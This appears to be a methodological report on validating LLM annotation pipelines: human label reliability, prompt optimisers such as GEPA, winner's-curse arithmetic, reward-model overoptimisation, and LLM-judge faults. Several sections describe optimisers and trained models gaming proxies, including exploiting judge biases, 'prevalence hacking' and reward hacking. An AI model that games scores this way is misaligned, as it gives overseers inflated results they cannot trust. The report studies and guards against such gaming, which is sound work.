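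Calculating the ceiling from the same labels used for scoring is also a problem, because the estimate then partly reflects the noise in those labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits the annotators of each text into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the model against the other. If a model clearly beats the ceiling, the paper attributes this to a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures rather than superhuman performance.

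If the team knows how often its coders err, it can also work backwards from agreement to accuracy:

a = (agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

With 86% agreement and coders who are right 90% of the time, the pipeline's estimated accuracy is 95%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a fuller version for LLM judges, with separate rates for misses and false alarms. Both versions assume that people and the model err independently, given the true answer. The imitating pipeline breaks that assumption so badly that its estimated accuracy is an impossible 106%, which at least alerts the team. Partial imitation is harder to spot. A pipeline that shares 10 of the coders' 30 errors and makes 20 of its own is right on 90% of transcripts, but its estimated accuracy is 96%.

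### Fourteen studies relabelled

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) examined how far human labels deserve to be the standard. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models labelled all the texts, as did the three authors, who were doctoral students and didn't discuss the texts. Another 165 people, all crowd workers, each labelled 20 texts from one study. All the annotators used the same codebooks.

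The three coders' agreement varied enormously. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where they did no better than chance. The authors split the tasks into two groups of seven at an alpha of 0.4:

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the coders (12 of 13 models) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
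| Models match one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models, coders unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering "yes". It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Only Mistral 7B, the oldest of the 13 models, fell clearly short of the human benchmark. Crowd workers did worse than the models. On the 20-text samples, their average alpha with the three coders was 0.20, against 0.33 for the models.

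So most of the models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. This is more impressive for the first group of tasks than for the second, where the coders' agreement with one another reached an alpha of only 0.28.

The concentration of disagreement in particular texts is more informative. The third coder and the models both disagreed more on texts that the other two coders disputed, which would not happen if coders slipped at the same random rate on every text. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Disagreement among annotators predicted disagreement with the model far better than the annotators' gender, race or education did. Part of that link is arithmetic, because no single label can match all the annotators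 when they contradict each other.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the pattern to ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules. They also asked five subject specialists to label 20 texts from one of two studies. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% where the models were divided.

Labellers can also disagree because a text is difficult rather than ambiguous. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people to check emissions figures taken from company reports. One company's figure was correct, but only 21% accepted it, because recognising it as correct required knowledge of two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. A team can use disagreement to choose which texts to examine, but someone still has to work out whether each one is ambiguous or just hard.

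#### A clearer codebook

One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether advice to American presidents in Cold War crises dealt mainly with an adversary's domestic politics or with military matters. Its codebook was rewritten with clearer definitions, examples and guidance for mixed cases, and the coders and models labelled the same 100 texts again. Agreement among the three coders, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

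The coders may have improved partly because they had read the texts before. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or the new codebook. Disagreement among them fell from 0.42 to 0.29 on the Gini measure. Their agreement with the three coders rose from 60% to 66%, but with only 20 texts that difference could easily be due to chance. A clearer codebook probably reduces disagreement, but this is only one task, and a trial on new texts would be more convincing.

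#### Should human labels take precedence?

When a model and a coder disagree, either may be wrong, or the codebook may allow both answers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't automatically side with the human. Their evidence supports this but doesn't show that the models are right, because the study measured agreement and had no independent record of the correct answers. Errors that coders and models share count as agreement, as in the speed-date study.

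The human benchmark also had weaknesses. The authors did the labelling themselves and had an interest in the result. They had no training or practice round, and they worked from codebooks that they had rebuilt from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models under test. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more closely. They compared their labels with the original ones in three studies and found no sign that they disagreed with the original coders more than with one another. They also ran three further tasks with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. On one of these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who reached 0.45 among themselves. The 14 main tasks were all binary, but one of the extra tasks had three categories and another had twelve.

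A model's score also depends on who labelled the reference data. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students and one experienced linguist label evaluative language in TED talks. The students didn't reach high agreement, and the LLMs' labels matched the experienced linguist's most closely. The same models would have scored lower against the students' labels.

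Nakamura and colleagues also didn't tune their models to match the coders, so their results may not hold for a pipeline that an optimiser has selected for agreement.

### Correcting toward the wrong coefficient

Researchers who know that their pipeline makes errors often correct its results using a small set of human-labelled cases. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) objects that noisy human labels give the correction the wrong destination. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly sales depend on how much of a story a television advertisement tells. People rate each advertisement, and each rating equals the true value plus a random error. The coefficient from a regression on the human ratings is then:

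β(human ratings) = β(true construct) × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between advertisements, the same ratio that discounts a top-scoring prompt's lead in regressional Goodhart. If the true coefficient is 0.50 and the reliability is 0.7, the coefficient estimated from the human ratings will average 0.35. A perfect correction would move the pipeline's estimate to 0.35. Rating more advertisements would narrow the margin of error around 0.35 without bringing the estimate closer to 0.50.

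The paper confirms the result in a simulation and examines 10,489 advertisements with 14,164 human annotations. Uncorrected model labels sometimes gave coefficients closer to the reliability-adjusted estimate than the human labels did, mostly for the features that raters disagreed on most. This doesn't justify skipping the correction, because researchers can rarely tell from standard validation measures when the uncorrected labels will be closer. The paper's remedy requires a second, independent rater, whose errors help separate the construct from the first rater's noise.

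The formula covers only random error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that systematic error biases results in a particular direction, which need not be toward zero. Yes-or-no labels also need a different factor because their error depends on the true value, as a true "yes" can only be mislabelled as "no". The argument also assumes that every advertisement has a true value, but Nakamura and colleagues doubt that every text has one.

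### When annotators see the model's answer

People asked to review a model's labels tend to accept the suggestions in front of them, which psychologists call anchoring, so their review may not produce good reference labels. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four policy experts, who assigned topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph of interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's labels shown. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa, as a percentage) was 43.9% unaided and 71.5% with suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it involved only four people and an early-2024 model.

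A larger experiment found the same effect a year later. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected about 7,000 annotations of community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. These majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they had them. With suggestions, the annotators felt more confident but didn't work faster.

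The suggestions also changed the apparent results. People identified "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccine decisions in 4 of 200 quotations when they worked unaided, and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels. In an example of causal Goodhart, GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own answers hadn't changed. The usual reliability check wouldn't reveal the problem, because annotators who follow the same suggestions also agree with one another.

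The task was subjective, so the experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. Some suggestions may have reminded annotators of themes they had missed. Beck and colleagues used a task with known answers. They told 2,784 people that an AI had extracted emissions figures from company reports, and planted errors among the figures. People caught 82% of the misspelled or invented values and about 77% of the values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. Everyone saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these errors people would have avoided by working alone. It still suggests that reviewers tend to miss the errors a codebook is meant to prevent.

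Some obvious fixes didn't help much. A bonus for the most accurate annotators had no clear effect. When annotators had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Annotators sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who favoured it.

Changing when or how people see the model's answer may work better. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset of speaker attributes, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgement, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model had identified some cases that people overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, makes reviewers choose between two conflicting model outputs instead of approving a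 single output.

### A procedure for the transcript project

The evidence supports the following order of work, although none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

1. Label blind to model output. The coders label all 600 transcripts before they see any model's answers. The team can still use a model to look for omissions afterwards.

2. Double-code a random sample, or all 600 if the budget allows. Two coders work separately, and the team calculates their agreement before they discuss anything. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports its human agreement this way, with a kappa of 0.68, because agreement after discussion would reflect the consensus and not how reliably people could apply the rules.

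3. Review disagreements without assuming that either side is right. The reviewer sees the transcript and both labels, but not who or what produced them, and can choose either label or record that the codebook allows both. Using several different models helps. In the earlier example, comparing the coders with the careful pipeline yields 45 disagreements, which include all 30 of the coders' errors. Comparing them with the imitator yields 15 disagreements and none of the coders' errors. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of transcripts on which everyone agreed. A model can screen for suspicious labels as well. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) puts a human label in the prompt and flags it if the model gives a different answer anyway. But the model shouldn't have the final say, since *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) warns that cleaning a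 test set with one model can favour similar models.

4. Revise the codebook. If the coders keep disagreeing about doctors, the team adds a rule that mentioning one isn't enough by itself. Nakamura and colleagues found that explicit classification rules improved agreement between models and people by about three percentage points, more than any other part of the prompt they varied. The coders then relabel every transcript that the new rule could affect, including those on which they had agreed, and try the revised codebook on fresh transcripts. If some remain ambiguous, the team marks them as such. Coding every unclear case as "no" would raise agreement but could make the labels less valid.

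5. Freeze the labels and the codebook before tuning starts. If the team later changed labels whenever a promising pipeline disagreed with them, the pipeline would be helping to set its own target. When someone finds a clear mistake, the team issues a new version of the labels and rescores every version of the pipeline against it. *TamilEOT* keeps its corrections in a separate file and recalculates all later figures from that file.

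## Optimising the pipeline and allowing for gains due to selection

Once the transcript team has frozen the labels, it can start changing the pipeline. A person might try ten prompts in an afternoon, while a prompt optimiser, a program that writes, tests and discards prompts automatically, can try hundreds. Either way, the team keeps the version that scores highest on the tuning set, and that version's score is usually partly due to luck. On a small tuning set, luck can account for most of the apparent gain. Rare scoring faults are more dangerous, because a long enough search will find one, and the pipeline can then get worse while its score rises.

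### How a prompt optimiser works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that rewrites a pipeline's prompts and leaves the underlying model unchanged. The user supplies a pipeline with simple starting prompts, some labelled cases, a scoring function and a budget of runs. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, splits the cases into a feedback set, which it uses to find mistakes, and a selection set, which it uses to compare versions. It then repeats five steps until the budget runs out:

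1. Propose. GEPA picks one of the versions it has kept so far and one prompt within it to change.
2. Run. It runs that version on a few cases from the feedback set and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and output.
3. Score. The scoring function marks each output and can add a comment in words, such as an error message or the criterion that the output failed.
4. Reflect. A language model reads the prompt, the records, the marks and the comments, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
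5. Keep or discard. GEPA runs the new version on the same few cases. If the score hasn't improved, it drops the new version. Otherwise it adds the version to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set.

At the end, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the selection set.

In the transcript project, the pipeline might label a hospital porter's transcript "health" when the coders did not. The reflecting model is given the transcript, the pipeline's reasoning and the coders' label, and adds a rule that a workplace is not a reason for leaving. This rule improves the pipeline, but if the coders had mislabelled the transcript, the model would be just as likely to write a rule that fits their mistake.

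To choose which version to build on, GEPA finds the top versions for each selection case, removes any that another version equals or beats on every case, and picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more cases. A search that always builds on the version with the best average tends to get stuck refining one idea. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two approaches on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Average test scores rose by 12.4 points with GEPA's rule and by 6.1 points when the search always built on the current best.

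GEPA compares every surviving version on the selection set and returns the one that scores best. This report therefore counts those cases as part of the tuning set, although the GEPA paper calls them a validation set and GEPA doesn't use them to write prompts. The team still needs a separate held-out set.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A prompt's score on a sample of transcripts can be written as:

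score = quality + error

In this calculation, quality means the accuracy the prompt would reach against the same coders' labels on unlimited transcripts, and error means the chance deviation from that accuracy in a particular sample. The calculation therefore covers only the overfitting gap. The effects of any faults in the labels are included in quality, so the calculation does not reveal them.

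Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, that the prompts have a mean quality of μ, and that the errors average zero. To predict quality from score, one needs the slope of the line relating them, which is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Error is unrelated to quality, so the covariance is just Var(quality). The variance of the score is Var(quality) + Var(error). This gives:

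r = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

expected quality = μ + r × (score − μ)

The ratio r is the same discount as in regressional Goodhart. It applies to the top-scoring prompt as well as to one chosen at random, because the other prompts' scores add no information about a prompt's quality once its own score is known.

Now suppose the team writes 50 prompts and tests each on its own random sample of 100 transcripts. The prompts are 80% accurate on average, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The sampling error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so r = 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. The scores have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. The highest of 50 independent normal values is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt should score about 90%. Its expected true accuracy is 80 + 0.2 × 10, or 82%, so about eight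 points of its ten-point lead over the average are due to sampling error.

The same calculation for larger samples gives:

| Transcripts per prompt | Sampling error | r | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 0.2 | 90% | 82% |
| 300 | 2.3 points | 0.43 | 87% | 83% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 0.8 | 85% | 84% |

Using more transcripts produces a better prompt but a lower winning score, so anyone who compared the three searches by their winning scores would choose the worst prompt. With 1,600 transcripts, the team also gets a prompt nearly as good as the best one available, since the truly best of 50 such prompts averages about 84.5%.

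Trying more prompts is a poor substitute for more transcripts. With 500 prompts and 100 transcripts each, the winning prompt's expected score rises from 90% to almost 94%, but its expected quality rises only from 82.0% to 82.7%.

A team can estimate r by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of its scores. In the first example this gives 20 − 16 = 4, which is correct. But with only 50 prompts, the estimate has a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be 0 or 8. Scoring the winner once on the held-out set is simpler and more reliable.

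#### Prompts tested on the same cases

Real optimisers usually test every prompt on the same transcripts, which makes the selection effect smaller. If the sample happens to contain many easy transcripts, all the scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change. Only error specific to individual prompts can make the wrong prompt rank first.

Suppose three quarters of the error variance in the 100-transcript example is common to all the prompts. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 2 points, so r for comparisons between prompts is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The winning prompt now leads the average by about 6.4 points instead of 10. Half of that lead is real, and luck contributes about 3 points rather than 8. The shared error still moves all the scores up or down together, typically by about 3.5 points, so the team can trust a comparison between two prompts more than either prompt's measured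 accuracy.

The model is too simple in two other ways. An optimiser's prompts descend from one another, so 50 of them behave like a smaller number of independent attempts, and luck raises the best score by less. Reflection is also meant to make later prompts better than earlier ones, but the calculation treats all of them as draws from a fixed population. An optimiser can therefore achieve more than the formula predicts, but we can't tell how much more from the winning score.

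### When more searching does harm

If scoring errors are normal, a longer search may be wasteful, but it never lowers the winner's expected quality. Sampling error is close to normal, so it can't by itself make searching harmful. The danger comes from rare prompts whose scores are far above their quality.

To include these, let quality now mean the share of transcripts that the pipeline really labels correctly. Take the 1,600-transcript example and suppose that one prompt in a thousand happens to trigger a fault in the harness, the code that computes the score. Such a prompt scores 99% but is right on only 60% of transcripts. The winner then looks like this:

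| Prompts tried | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| 50 | 85.7% | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| 500 | 91.6% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 | 98.9% | 60.2% | 86.6% |

The score rises with every row of the table, but quality peaks early and then falls sharply. The team can't detect this fall on the held-out set if it scores that set with the same harness. If the faulty prompts had been of average quality (80%), a very long search would have ended at 80%, no better than picking a prompt at random. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result implies.

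Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't locate the turning point in advance, because they don't know the mathematical form of the error. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default under strong optimisation, and conclude that there should be a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI systems. The first part of the argument applies to pipelines too, because fifty ordinary scores contain almost no information about a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand. It is less clear that harm is the default, since such a fault has to exist and the search has to be strong enough to reach it. A pipeline team can also avoid the need for prediction by having experts review the leading version at several points during the search, and ending the search when its quality stops rising.

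### The reward-model experiments

The best-known measurement of such a turning point comes from chatbots. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. They then optimise the chatbot to score well with the reward model, which serves as a proxy much as an LLM judge does.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to compare the proxy's score with real quality at many points during optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

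The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, the researchers used the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the original and grows as those probabilities diverge. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

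Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score closely followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both have different values for the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

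With best-of-n, the gold score rises slowly to its peak as n grows, then declines even more slowly. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it would peak at about 1,400 answers, and the gain would not disappear until about 200 billion. Someone who picks the best of 20 answers therefore faces little risk of this kind of decline.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores that declined less, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the two methods can't be compared by KL divergence. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping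 early.

If the proxy's error were independent normal noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. The gold score fell instead, so such noise can't be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 era and is now mainly of historical interest. It also measured only the distance between one model and another. With a real reward model, the labels may also not match what people want, and the design leaves out this source of error.

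#### Later work

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimise. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results too, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the gold score. Judges are known to tend to favour longer answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

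The OpenAI experiment left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

More optimisation helps until K reaches log M. Beyond that point, the data don't contain enough information to distinguish the best answers, so further optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so n, the number of answers to choose from, can grow roughly in proportion to M, the number of comparisons.

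The derivation treats answers as independent normal draws that noisy comparisons help to rank, which is close to the model of the 50 prompts. The slow growth also follows from this assumption, since the highest of n normal values rises roughly as √(2 log n).

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that depends on data. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the finding that each further gain requires many times more data. The gold standard was again a model, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers.

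### What prompt optimisation achieves on unseen cases

Rewriting a prompt is a much weaker form of optimisation than retraining a model, and on average it improves results on cases the optimiser hasn't seen. Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA, a prompt optimiser, on six tasks, including mathematics, fact-checking and questions that require several searches. The average test score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. Prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so most of the gain wasn't specific to one model.

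The averages hide some failures. With Qwen3 8B, a variant of GEPA that merges two successful versions of the prompt lowered the test score on one instruction-following task from 36.9 to 28.2. The starting prompt stays in GEPA's pool, so the version it returned must have scored at least as well on the selection set, and anyone who relied on that set would have replaced the starting prompt with a worse one.

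#### The HALLMARK test

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate an overfitting gap. HALLMARK is a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated citations in scientific papers. Kim et al. used GEPA to improve the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They scored each version by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fabricated citations flagged and the share of valid ones not flagged. GEPA tuned the prompt on 200 citations, and the final test used 831 others.

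| Prompt | Balanced accuracy, tuning set | Balanced accuracy, held-out set | Fabricated citations flagged, held-out set | Valid citations flagged, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.700 | 0.702 | 87.1% | 46.8% |
| Optimised prompt | 0.800 | 0.761 | 74.6% | 22.4% |

Of the 10-point gain on the tuning set, 5.9 points carried over to the held-out set. The 4.1-point gap is about what the selection calculation predicts, but it comes from a single run. A score on 200 citations has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the true overfitting gap could be close to zero or twice the measured size.

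The optimised prompt flags fewer citations of both kinds, so part of the 5.9-point gain left after allowing for selection could come simply from requiring more evidence before flagging anything. A textbook model of detection gives a rough estimate of that part. It assumes that the evidence for fabricated and valid citations follows two normal curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the best threshold for the starting prompt would have raised its balanced accuracy to about 0.73. The remaining 3 points or so would reflect a better ability to tell the two kinds of citation apart.

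Whether the optimised prompt is better also depends on how it is used. Kim and colleagues consider it realistic that 2% of citations in submitted papers are fabricated. At that rate, 3.7% of the starting prompt's flags would be correct, compared with 6.4% of the optimised prompt's. Reviewers would waste less time on false flags, but the tool would miss 25% of fabricated citations instead of 13%. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which may not be what a conference wants.

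The held-out score also depends on how the benchmark defines a fabricated citation, and disagreement over that definition is part of the proxy gap. About 27% of the entries labelled fabricated in the test set refer to real works with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. When Kim and colleagues removed these entries, 12 of 20 tool configurations changed rank.

A reflecting model reads individual failures, so it can easily write details of the tuning cases into the prompt. One of the optimised prompts in the GEPA paper, for example, illustrates a general search strategy with the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks like a leftover from a training question. Other teams could copy the precaution taken by Kim and colleagues, who told the model to describe patterns of failure in general terms and not to copy authors' names, titles or statistics about the data.

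#### Which score carries over

The score used to optimise a pipeline can hold up on fresh data while other measures of the same pipeline get worse. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a prompt for checking whether a cited source supports a claim. The researchers chose it on 208 cases for its recall, the share of supported claims that it accepts. On 802 fresh cases its recall rose from 0.898 to 0.942, but its kappa, a measure of overall agreement, fell from 0.463 to 0.384. An alternative prompt reached a kappa of 0.567 on the same fresh cases, so it would have been the better choice for a team that cared about overall agreement. The chosen prompt identified only 48% of unsupported claims, against 72% for the alternative. The researchers accepted this trade because they considered it worse to discard a genuine citation than to send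 a doubtful one for review.

Larger drops also occur, such as that of a judge tuned to 80% that fell to 51.9%, which the next section examines.

#### Do optimisers learn from their mistakes?

Many prompt optimisers are modelled on how neural networks learn. In ordinary training, a gradient is a set of numbers that shows how to change each of a network's weights to reduce its error. "Textual gradient" methods use written criticism instead. In three separate requests, a language model describes how an answer should change, describes how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and rewrites the prompt.

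In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods behave as the analogy predicts. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard science questions, logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with invented operators, with 30 training questions for each. If the criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should have ruined the prompts, but in most comparisons it did no detectable harm. Ten passes through the same 30 questions should also have led to overfitting, but accuracy on those questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first.

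Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly supplies general advice, such as to reason step by step, keep the answer short enough to finish, or avoid giving up, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. Such advice should carry over well to new questions. Their view is also a reason to interpret gains cautiously, since a pipeline may score better only because its answers are now in a form the harness can read. Agrawal and colleagues produced the reverse effect when they set GEPA to lower a model's score. By adding irrelevant trivia to a prompt, GEPA cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The model now ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

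The study covered one model, with only five runs per setting when the optimiser tested candidates on 50 validation questions before accepting them. Those comparisons had a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect, so harm from wrong labels could have gone unnoticed. In one exploratory test, wrong validation answers did reduce accuracy on the arithmetic task. The lack of overfitting also doesn't rule out a selection effect, because a prompt can score well on 50 questions by luck without memorising any of them. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, choosing among five candidates at each step beat accepting every rewrite, whereas checking a single candidate before accepting it made no detectable difference. The benefit seemed to come from having more candidates to choose from, which also inflates the winner's score.

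One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles succeeded because of a false rule. The rule was that the puzzles always have definite answers, so the model should reason further whenever it was inclined to answer "unknown". In fact, a character's honesty is sometimes impossible to determine, and "unknown" is then the right answer. The rule arose when an LLM critic wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite solution and the optimiser applied the claim to all of them. It raised the score because "unknown" is rarely correct and the model had been using it too often.

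Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking". It also worked on the test questions, because "unknown" was rare there too, so the whole gain would look genuine on an ordinary held-out set. A set of puzzles in which "unknown" was often the right answer would expose it. The transcript team could do a similar check by scoring its tuned prompt separately on the few speakers who left because of an accident at work.

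## Finding exploited faults in judges, metrics and harnesses

Testing a pipeline on fresh cases removes luck from its score but not faults in the scoring. A fault may lie in the LLM judge, the formula for the score, the harness or the labels, and an optimiser tends to keep versions that exploit it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes eleven such faults from several months of prompt optimisation on working systems. In one case, a prompt with no marking criteria left scored higher than every working version. Controlled experiments support Wahi's main claim that optimisation finds and exploits a judge's biases, although it doesn't find all of them. Most of the faults leave traces that a team can look for, such as identical scores for every case or a stock phrase that spreads through the outputs.

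### How an LLM judge scores

The harness sends the judge a prompt containing the task, the output to be marked and usually a rubric, which is a written list of what counts as good. The judge replies in text, and a parser, the part of the harness that reads replies, extracts the verdict. The verdict can be a mark on a scale, a preference between two outputs, or a yes or no for each criterion in the rubric. For yes-or-no criteria, the harness often takes a weighted average, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026):

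score = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weight

Each verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the transcript team gave a weight of 3 to identifying the speaker's reason for leaving and 1 to quoting the speaker, an explanation with a genuine quotation but the wrong reason would score 0.25.

Features of the text that have nothing to do with quality can change a judge's verdict. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that marks shift when researchers reorder the rubric, rename the score levels or change the reference answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, such as favouring longer answers, and found that most judges had many kinds of severe bias. Strong judges had them too, though one of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now an old model.

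### Why a consistent bias matters more in a loop

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's mark as a sum:

mark = true quality + bias + noise

Noise mostly averages out over many cases. Bias doesn't, but it can mislead an optimiser only if it depends on something the optimiser can change. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical follow-up to the field report, that a constant bias is harmless here. If a judge gives every output one point too many, the versions keep the same order and the optimiser picks the same winner.

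Suppose a judge marks the transcript pipeline's explanations out of 10 and adds a point whenever one contains the words "under the codebook definition". If 5% of explanations contain them, the average mark is 0.05 too high, which hardly matters in a single evaluation. But if an optimiser tries a prompt that puts the words in every explanation, the average rises by 0.95 with no improvement in the analysis, and this prompt beats another that makes the explanations half a point better. The optimiser then bases its next prompts on the winning one.

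To look for exploitation, *Rubric Dropout* scores each version of the model with both the judge used for training and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls, so a growing gap between them suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and it won't reveal a bias that the two share.

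### The PROCTOR field report

Wahi's observations come from ten suites, or sets of test cases. Nine cover commercial contracts and compliance policies, and the tenth covers the quality of code in 54 software repositories. The suites use three kinds of score:

- In the compliance suites, each case gets separate scores for classifying a contract clause, extracting the right passage and giving the right rationale.
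- In two contract suites, an LLM judge decides whether free-form output satisfies a written statement of what it should contain.
- In the code suite, a judge rates each repository from 1 to 5, and the harness compares its ratings with reference ratings.

Wahi developed PROCTOR in response to the early failures. One model diagnoses the failed cases, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. A coordinating agent then applies the change and reruns the cases, subject to mechanical checks that overrule the reviewer.

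#### The prompt that won by breaking

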